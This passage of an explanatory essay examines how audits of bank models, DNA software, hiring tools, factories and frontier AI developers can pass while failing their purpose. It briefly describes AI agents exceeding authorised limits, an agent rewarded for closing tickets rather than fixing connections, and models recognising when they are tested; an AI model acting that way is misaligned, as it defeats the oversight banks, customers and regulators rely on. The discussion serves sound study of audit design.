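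The increases also lose money. Suppose each customer with the old limit pays an average of $150 a year in interest and fees, and each default costs the bank $4,000. The 10,000 customers with unchanged limits bring in $1.5 million, and their 200 defaults cost $0.8 million, leaving $0.7 million. If doubling the limit doubles both the average payment and the cost of each default, the other 10,000 customers bring in $3 million, and their 400 defaults cost $3.2 million. The bank loses $200,000 on them, which is a good reason to stop raising limits.

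Suppose instead that customers with the higher limit borrow so much that they pay an average of $500 each. They bring in $5 million, so the bank makes $1.8 million after defaults, well over twice what it makes from the group with the old limit. But an extra 200 people have still defaulted. A bank that looked only at its finances would consider this a success, even though the card department's stated purpose was to lend to people who could repay. Regulators let the bank set a model's objectives, so the bank's outcomes analysis may never count these 200 people unless the model's stated purpose includes avoiding such defaults.

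Monitoring continues after the first year because products, customers and markets change. If unemployment rises and defaults increase equally in both groups of eligible customers, the economy is the likely cause. If defaults rise much faster among those with doubled limits, the bank may have given them more credit than they can manage in a bad year. The bank must keep a comparison group to tell these situations apart.

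### One model, two decisions

Many banks keep an inventory of their models, including those under development. The Federal Reserve wants the inventory to contain enough information for the bank to understand the risks of individual models and their combined risk. Models that share data or an assumption can fail together.

In the example, the bank uses one model to raise limits and to decide how much to set aside for losses. For the customers with doubled limits, it expects 200 defaults at $8,000 each, so it sets aside $1.6 million, but it loses $3.2 million. The same mistake leads the bank to lend too much and set aside too little. If the inventory lists only the original use, nobody reading it will see that both decisions depend on the same model.

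A bank that buys its model may not receive the code, the data or a full account of the method, because the vendor considers them proprietary. Regulators still expect the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to use monitoring and outcomes analysis to check that the model remains fit for purpose. The bank could run its credit-limit trial without seeing the vendor's code. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that SR 26-2 does not explicitly require contingency plans for disruptions to a vendor's service, which regulators had asked for in the 2011 guidance.

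When internal auditors take part in model risk management, the Federal Reserve generally expects them to check the process without repeating the validation. They assess whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow its policies. For the credit-limit model, an internal auditor might read the reviewer's report, find the concern about higher limits, and ask who responded and what evidence they used.

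This saves the bank from paying for the same analysis twice, but it works only if the reviewer noticed the problem. If the reviewer accepted the model's old target without question, the auditor may find a complete file with no open concerns. An auditor could guard against this by occasionally having someone redo a validation without seeing the original report, then comparing the two validations.

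### More discretion for banks

SR 26-2 gives banks much more freedom than the guidance it replaced. The 2011 document called for banks to review each model at least once a year, and for the board or its delegates to review model policies annually. The new guidance sets no timetable. It is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it.

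The case for flexibility is that reviewers' time is limited. Suppose a bank has 500 models and 25 reviewers. If it reviews every model each year, each reviewer has about two and a half weeks per model. If it reviews the 100 most important models every year and the other 400 every four years, each reviewer has just over six weeks per model, which may be long enough to question the model's purpose as well as check its calculations.

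The bank may misjudge which models are important. Under that schedule, the lending model that the bank tried out on 300 customers could go four years without a proper review. A bank that wants to spend less on reviews also has a reason to call more of its models immaterial.

Supervisors also state that the guidance is not enforceable and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) differs slightly, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. A footnote in SR 26-2 supports the FDIC's version, since supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk results in a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An examiner could therefore criticise the credit-limit programme if it endangered the bank, but not just because the bank had skipped a step in the guidance.

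The regulators also narrowed the definition of a model. In 2011 it was a quantitative method that turns data into estimates using statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories. Now the method has to be "complex", and the regulators exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theories. If the card department replaced its model with a rule that doubles the limit of everyone who has paid on time for 12 months, the rule would not be a model under SR 26-2, although it could put just as many customers into debt. The bank's other controls should still cover the rule, but an auditor who looks only at the model inventory may miss it.

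The United Kingdom, by contrast, has extended model risk management to a wider range of decision-support tools and to AI components within a bank's workflows through its guidance SS1/23, according to Moody's *One inventory, one lifecycle*. Moody's and Risk.net also surveyed banks and found that 67 per cent of investment banks, 58 per cent of retail banks and 52 per cent of commercial banks described their model governance as mature, meaning that they had a central inventory, defined risk tiers, independent validation and oversight. The banks were rating themselves, and a bank could meet all four conditions without knowing whether its customers were better off.

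### Agents outside the guidance

The regulators excluded generative AI (which produces text or other content) and agentic AI (which can act on its own) from SR 26-2 because both are new and changing quickly. Banks must choose suitable controls for these systems through their general risk management. American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must now sort out many of the problems themselves.

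The OCC's April 2026 bulletin announcing the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, would come "in the near future". By the end of November there was no sign of it. The regulators made a similar request in March 2021, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021), but banks' answers from then would be a poor guide to the agents they use now.

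CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report from June, describes examiners asking banks where they use AI in areas such as lending and whether they have "kill switches". By October, examiners were also asking how banks approve and track the actions of AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources. The questions they describe are mostly about whether a bank can control its systems, so an examiner could get good answers to all of them without learning whether the systems help customers.

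State regulators have written their own framework. It includes opening questions, a list of documents to request, and an optional worksheet for ranking each use of AI by risk, according to National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners*. Alabama will use it from 2027. National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations* reports that the department told banks the framework is not a mandatory checklist.

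An examiner's simplest question is where the bank uses AI, and the answer may be "nowhere". PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* suggests that an examiner could test that answer by asking for the bank's lists of software, vendors and approved tools, and for records of recent changes to its platforms. The person answering may honestly not know that a vendor added AI in a routine update, or that employees are using a chatbot without permission.

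### Purpose as permission

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for examining how banks use AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for the technology. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It isn't binding, but banks usually follow such guidance closely, according to *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026). *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (National Law Review) reports that the OCC also told examiners not to expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

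The OCC's framework starts with purpose, but uses the word in yet another sense. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* summarises this part as establishing which actions a system is authorised to perform. That is close to the system's intended use, but differs from the result the bank wants and from the importance of the model's job.

Suppose a bank gives customers an AI agent that can raise their credit limits during a chat. The purpose "helps customers manage their credit" would be useless to an examiner, because almost any action fits it. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC suggests that banks set boundaries they can test. The bank might write that the agent may raise a limit by up to $500, once a year, for a customer whose income the bank has verified, and must pass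 every other request to staff. A tester could then ask for a $501 increase, ask for two increases in a year, or claim an income the bank hasn't verified.

The tester has to run each test many times, because an AI system can respond differently to the same request. The OCC recognises that conventional validation may not suit such systems. If the agent exceeds its $500 limit in one of every 100 attempts, a single run will almost certainly miss the fault, while 300 runs have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it. The tester also has to repeat the tests when the supplier changes the underlying model.

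Any action outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. If the agent gives a $600 increase to a customer who can easily afford it, both the customer and the bank benefit, but the agent has still ignored a limit and may do so again when more is at stake. Mayer Brown, which advises companies on AI contracts, recommends writing the same limits into the supplier's contract. That makes them easier to enforce, but a precise contract can still reward the wrong result, as the broadband company's did.

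The OCC bases the strength of controls on the consequences of a failure. It notes that a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Its examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). Its method for assigning tiers also scores each use on whether the bank can trace an output to a reason that satisfies its legal duties, such as telling people why it refused them credit.

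A bank may respond by requiring a person to approve each increase. The OCC cautions that this person needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop what the system proposes. Effective challenge requires much the same things, but here they apply to individual decisions, and time matters more. An employee who reviews 600 proposed increases in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each.

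Even with a careful employee, the agent could stay within all its limits and still fail its purpose. Suppose it gives $500 increases to 20,000 customers with verified incomes, many of whom already owe other lenders more than they can repay. Every increase is authorised, so an examiner who tests the limits will find nothing wrong. To find out whether the increases do harm, the bank would have to withhold them from some eligible customers at random, as it did with the older model, and compare how often customers in each group fall behind on their payments.

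## How can a system pass its audit and still fail its purpose?

An auditor can do everything the rules require and still approve a system that fails the people it should serve. The requirements may be so vague that almost any test satisfies them, or precise but about something other than the system's purpose. Auditors may also lose money by reporting what they find. Researchers have documented these problems in audits of DNA software, hiring tools and factories.

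### What counts as "considering" something

A swab from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people. Crime laboratories use *probabilistic genotyping software* to help judge whether a suspect was one of them. The software produces a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed, divided by its probability if an unknown person contributed instead. A high ratio is evidence that the suspect contributed. The result depends partly on the analyst's estimate of how many people's DNA is in the sample, which the analyst enters into the software.

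A laboratory has to run its own test of the software before using it in criminal cases. The test should establish which kinds of sample the laboratory can analyse reliably, and some judges have excluded results for samples outside that range. In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for these tests. One federal judge has since treated compliance with ASB 018 and similar standards as a reason to admit a program's results, so a weak standard could affect a trial.

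In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) treat the laboratories' tests as audits. They compared the standard ASB 018 with five public reports on STRmix, a program that 91 US laboratories use. All five reports complied when the researchers read each requirement as permissively as its wording allowed, but the laboratories still fell short of the standard's aims at every stage.

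| Stage | What the standard aims for | What laboratories did |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the software together with the analyst | Two gave the software the true number of contributors instead of an analyst's estimate |
| Expectations | Define acceptable performance in advance | Called results "high" or "expected", often without giving a figure |
| Testing | Measure performance on many types of sample | All tested accuracy only on DNA from one person |
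| Judgement | Decide where the software should not be used | None ruled out any type of sample because of the errors they found |
| Reporting | Let outsiders check the work | Described mixtures as having "varying" amounts of DNA |

A laboratory that tests its software with the true number of contributors leaves out a source of error that will still occur in real cases, because analysts often get that number wrong. In a 2021 report from New York City's laboratory, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software wrongly excluded several real contributors as a result.

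ASB 018 requires a laboratory to "consider the effect of overestimating and underestimating the number of contributors". A laboratory can comply by changing the number and noting whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls. It does not have to find out how often its analysts miscount, or how often a miscount would implicate an innocent person.

The word "address" gives laboratories just as much latitude. The standard calls for them to address *precision*, meaning how much the result varies when the software analyses the same sample repeatedly. The Palm Beach sheriff's laboratory did so by suggesting that its tests of an earlier version, combined with its other experiments on the new one, were sufficient.

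Unless an audit sets an error limit in advance, no result has to count as a failure. The Maryland State Police reported that the software wrongly included people in up to 1.3 per cent of comparisons and wrongly excluded them in up to 16 per cent, and concluded that it had performed "as expected". Colorado's laboratory responded to several wrong exclusions by advising analysts to be cautious. Similarly, the Nimrod's safety case contained a long list of "open" and "unclassified" hazards that had been found but not acted on.

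Three of the five reports are older than the standard, and only Maryland's includes a claim of compliance. The study therefore shows what ASB 018 permits, and a strict assessor might reject some of the reports. Even so, laboratories that wrote their reports before the standard existed could claim compliance without changing anything. Jin and colleagues suspect that a standard this compatible with existing practice may lend that practice authority without improving it.

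The standard may be loosely worded for a good reason. Laboratories have different equipment and handle different cases, so a detailed rule that suits one may waste another's time. Jin and colleagues accept this, but they point out that a standard can require each laboratory to state a limit while letting it choose what that limit is.

### Rewriting the requirement

Jin and colleagues recommend that a standard specify who must act, the least they must do, and any earlier steps on which the work depends. The requirement about the number of contributors could then read:

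> Before testing, the laboratory shall list the types of mixture it intends to analyse in casework and state the highest error rate it will accept for each. Its own analysts shall estimate the number of contributors to at least 60 mixtures of each type, without knowing the true number, and run the software with their estimates. The laboratory shall publish all the results. If the results do not show that the error rate for a type is below the stated limit, the laboratory shall not report results for that type in court until it passes a new test.

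To comply, a laboratory now has to test its own analysts and stop using the software on any type of mixture that fails. Changing one number and seeing the result change is no longer enough.

Sixty mixtures are enough to test for an error limit of 5 per cent. If the software and analyst together got 5 per cent of mixtures wrong, they would have less than a 5 per cent chance of getting all 60 right, so a perfect score is good evidence that their error rate is lower. Maryland used 17 five-person mixtures in its main experiment. Even if it had got all of them right, its true error rate could have been as high as about 16 per cent.

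A stricter test will also fail some good laboratories. One with a true error rate of 1 per cent would make at least one mistake in 60 mixtures about 45 per cent of the time. Allowing one mistake in 93 mixtures would give about the same assurance, and the laboratory would fail only about a quarter of the time. The people who write the standard should have this argument about cost and risk instead of using vague wording to avoid it.

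A laboratory could still set itself a generous error limit, such as 20 per cent, but a defence lawyer could then ask in court why it had accepted one wrong answer in five. ASB 018 refers to giving a laboratory's "customers" confidence in its results. Jin and colleagues take "customers" to mean those who pay for the laboratory's services, such as prosecutors, and want defence lawyers to help write such standards too, because defendants suffer most from a false match.

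### Employers who decide whether the law applies

Precise wording is of little use if an organisation can decide that the requirement doesn't apply to it. New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless they ensure it has been audited for bias and give the required notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary.

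The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains, a tool meets this test if its output is the only factor in a decision, is the most important factor, or overrides conclusions based on other factors. Companies decide for themselves whether their tools meet the test. Suppose two shops buy the same software for scoring applicants. One interviews whoever scores highest, while the other gives equal weight to the score and a manager's reading of the application. Only the first shop needs an audit, although the software may be equally biased in both.

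For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues asked 155 students to act as job seekers and check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The 373 employers without a report had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not use the tools the law covers, some may have decided that theirs don't count, and others may have commissioned an audit and not published the result. The researchers call this *null compliance*, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an organisation is breaking the law because they cannot tell whether the law covers it.

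An employer with a bad audit result has good reason not to publish it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit could give the plaintiff evidence. This may help explain why nearly all the ratios they found were above four-fifths, the level below which US regulators see a warning sign.

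The law relies on complaints, but applicants cannot complain about a tool they don't know an employer uses. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks on employers.

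The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The city had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

### What a hiring audit measures

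When an employer does commission an audit, the auditor's calculation is clear. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The *selection rates* are 50 and 40 per cent, so the *impact ratio* for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule.

This calculation avoids the vagueness of ASB 018. Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that audit criteria must let an auditor form an "unambiguous opinion" on whether a system meets them. Most of these researchers work for BABL AI, which sells audits under Local Law 144. They are right that criteria should not be vague, but an auditor can form an unambiguous opinion on a question that doesn't test whether the system serves its purpose.

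The impact ratio does not measure whether a tool picks good workers. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would tend to score close to 1 for every large group, yet it would be useless to an employer looking for the best nurse or electrician. In the notation of the purpose test, the auditor calculates the ratio from the score S and the group G, without using the actual target Y or the ideal target Y*, and so never has to ask what the tool predicts.

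The city passed the law to expose discrimination, and employers already have a reason to care whether their new staff can do the job. But the impact ratio can miss discrimination too. If a tool scores applicants, the auditor reports how many people in each group scored above the median. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, who are all men. The audit would show an impact ratio of 1 even though no woman got an interview.

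In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 53 per cent of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and did not require the employers to act on these results, although other discrimination laws still applied.

Most audits also lacked information about some applicants' sex or race, and a reported ratio can change a great deal depending on who those people are. Let *a* be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, *s* the number of them whom the tool selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group nobody recorded. If all the unrecorded applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between

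s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

In the earlier example, suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If they were all women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27 per cent (40 in 150), if the tool rejected them all, to 60 per cent (90 in 150), if it selected them all. If the men's rate stayed at 50 per cent, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated this range wherever an audit disclosed how many people were missing, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, so Gerchick and colleagues also tried assuming that they had the same mix of groups as the rest. Under that assumption, 28 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. An auditor who reports a single ratio to two decimal places gives readers too much confidence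 in it, though neither figure shows that the tools discriminated.

The law also allows an audit to combine data from several employers. A company can therefore publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants, even if it sets a much higher cut-off than the other employers. If an auditor does not have enough real data, the law allows "test data" instead. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used random numbers as applicants' scores. Random scores will usually favour no group, even if the tool's scores for real applicants favour one.

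### Analysis choices that readers cannot see

A hiring auditor who uses random scores may mention it in a footnote, but some choices in an analysis leave no trace in the published result, and even the auditor may not know about them. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes mistakes of this kind in its own checks of safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for testing language models. Its results do not concern hiring tools.

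The researchers edited benchmark questions and checked whether two small models' answers changed. A trivial edit, such as a new label style for the answer options, should make little difference, while reversing a question's meaning should usually change the answer. But they had written the new label style to a part of the file that the scoring program did not read. On two of the benchmarks, the models received the original version of every question with this edit. An auditor who saw only the final figures would have concluded that formatting changes did not affect the models' answers.

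In another case, the program could interpret only 44 per cent of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. While fixing this, the researchers introduced another error. Their new program searched for the right answers only among the words to which the model assigned the highest probabilities, and when it found none, the measured effect of some edits fell to exactly zero. The researchers noticed only because they inspected the probabilities behind the scores.

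Li and colleagues propose that auditors withhold a verdict until an analysis has passed six checks, including whether each edit reached the model and whether a repair created a new fault. None of their own ten results could pass, because two of the six checks are only proposals. The study covers two models and 200 questions per benchmark, so it cannot show how often other auditors make such mistakes. But it gives a good reason to ask an auditor for a few raw examples, from the original input to the final score, before trusting a percentage.

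### Auditors whose clients choose them

Careful disclosure helps only if auditors want to find the truth, and many depend on the organisations they audit. Employers in New York, for example, hire their own auditors. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor who awarded "passes" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They saw no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool. Employers may not have published the failures, but an auditor who often fails clients' tools can also expect to have fewer clients.

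A system's developer can take part in the audit more directly. Colorado's report on STRmix begins with a memo from the laboratory's quality director saying that the developer had submitted the summary and data files. ASB 018 requires that "the laboratory shall validate" the software, but it does not make clear whether reviewing the developer's work is enough.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Many factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to commission a yearly pollution audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year experiment with 473 factories, the economists left about half under this system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent engineers to repeat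 some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited then cut their emissions, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

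How auditors are assigned and paid matters as well as whether anyone rechecks their work. Suppose the supplier of the broadband agent pays an auditor $50,000 a year, and rehires the auditor 90 per cent of the time after a pass and 30 per cent of the time after a fail. An honest fail then costs the auditor an average of $30,000 in lost fees the following year. If somebody rechecks one audit in ten, the penalty for a false pass has to exceed $300,000 before honesty pays better. If a regulator assigns auditors at random, an honest fail costs the auditor nothing, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

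The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show exactly how much each contributed. Its auditors had an easier job than most AI auditors, because an engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. If the rules had told auditors to "consider" soot, a second engineer would have had nothing definite to recheck. The state regulator could also punish a factory for polluting, so managers had a reason to act on an honest report.

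### Auditing frontier developers

In 2026 the companies that build the most advanced AI models, known as *frontier developers*, faced new rules and made new promises about outside scrutiny. Most of these concern the developer's own procedures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but not to hire an outside auditor. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), developers are also adopting new procedures to comply with rules in New York, Illinois and the European Union.

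In September, six companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that disliked its auditor's conclusions could withdraw. Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to *embedded evaluators*, independent specialists who would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.

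Embedded evaluators could learn much more than someone reading a published framework. They might notice that a team had skipped a test, or had run it ten times and reported the best result. But they would depend on the company for access, even if somebody else paid them. Bodkin and colleagues doubt whether organisations that rely on voluntary access can freely criticise the companies that grant it. Anthropic has called for governments to make embedded evaluators mandatory. That would remove some of this pressure if developers could not choose their own evaluators.

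AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of frontier AI, has proposed four *AI assurance levels*, from limited to very high. From the second level upwards, outside auditors would spend months with a developer. They would examine its systems and its management, security and safety procedures, and could interview staff about what happens in practice. Bodkin and colleagues consider this the broadest scope yet proposed for such audits.

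There is a reasonable case for checking AI developers against their own rules, because auditors have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk and a developer can revise its rules faster than a legislature can amend a law. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk. But many doubted that anyone could define a good limit for it, and one complained that a more concrete limit would have less to do with the real danger. Those who want sharper wording in audit standards have to take this seriously, because AI developers are trying to prevent events that have not happened, whereas crime laboratories already know what a false match is.

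Critics can object that a company that writes its own rules can write ones it will meet. An auditor may confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework without learning whether those tests would detect the danger, particularly if the model recognises when it is being tested. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, has the same limitation. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under it, but Bodkin and colleagues say its auditors check only whether management processes exist. To learn what effects the models have, an auditor would also have to examine incidents, near misses and how the models behave in ordinary use.

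None of these arrangements copies the Gujarat reforms. To copy them, developers could pay into a common fund, which a regulator would use to pay the auditors it assigns and a second team that repeats some of their tests. This would be harder than with factories, because there are few qualified auditors and each would need months to learn how a company works. Random assignment from a pool of three firms would also offer less protection than assignment from a pool of fifty. But rechecks could start sooner, since the second team could rerun a sample of the tests without studying the whole company.

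### Disclosing the conditions of an audit

Until auditors are more independent, readers of an audit need to know what conditions the auditors worked under. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary with six kinds of information. The table shows what an honestly completed card might contain for an audit of the broadband agent.

| Information | Possible entry for the broadband audit |
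|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Two software testers with no experience of customer support |
| What they evaluated | Whether the agent closes at least 80 per cent of tickets |
| How they evaluated it | They counted closures among 1,000 tickets from one month |
| Access and resources | Ticket records for three days; no contact with customers |
| Integrity | The supplier chose the auditors and paid them |
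| Review | Nobody outside the audit firm checked the work |

This card shows that a pass is no evidence that anyone's connection works. Auditors would also have to justify their choices and state their limitations. As in a safety case, they would have to state their assumptions too, including that a closed ticket means a working connection.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and 2025, for how fully they described the evaluations, giving each item 0, 1 or 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for explaining how they tested it, but only 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access. They averaged 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and 17 of the 20 scored zero on it. The researchers scored only what the reports disclosed, so a good evaluation could score badly if its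 report was brief.

The cards do not have to reveal trade secrets, because a company can black out sensitive details or add the information to a document it already publishes. But disclosure is a weaker remedy than the one in Gujarat. A customer who reads that the supplier chose and paid the auditors knows to be sceptical, but still does not know what independent auditors would have found. The auditors also still have the same reason to please the supplier. Regulators could use the cards to decide which audits to repeat.

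### Examining the people who built the system

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different safeguard, a *comprehension audit*, which would check whether an AI developer's staff understand what they are building. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues worry that employees will approve work they have not properly examined.

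In public code from 224 organisations, the median regular contributor's output rose by 183 per cent between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers made per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but the figures do not measure understanding, and private companies may work differently.

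In a comprehension audit, independent specialists choose a substantial piece of work, such as a new dataset or a change in how a model learns. They study the code and records, then question the people responsible in person, at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes. The staff must explain what they did, why, and how it could fail. They can use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer. At least one person must be able to answer each important question. Nobody has to explain exactly why a neural network behaves as it does, because no one in the field knows.

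The auditors then award a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. A fail halts any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem, and after repeated failures a whole department can lose its permission to release products. Staff can appeal, and the company may not punish individuals for a poor result. Few of the other arrangements for frontier developers set such definite consequences for a finding.

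Auditors would examine only a sample of the work. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 5 per cent would fail, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. These figures assume that an auditor always recognises poor understanding. If well-rehearsed staff fooled the auditors half the time, the chance of catching a failure in the first case would fall to about 90 per cent.

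No frontier developer has tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature and recommend a pilot with no binding penalties. They also recognise that staff might cram for the examination, that managers might use it to blame engineers, and that auditors who depend on a developer might mark generously. Short notice addresses the first concern, and a ban on punishment addresses the second. To address the third, auditors need the kind of independence that the Gujarat auditors had.

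Staff can understand a system thoroughly and still have given it the wrong target. The broadband agent's engineers might explain clearly how they rewarded it for closing tickets, why they chose a 24-hour limit for replies, and what happens when a customer writes back late. They could then pass under the proposed grading rules, which cover design, software, process, findings and the analysis of results. The auditors would discover the wrong target only if they also asked how the engineers knew that a customer who had stopped replying had a working connection.
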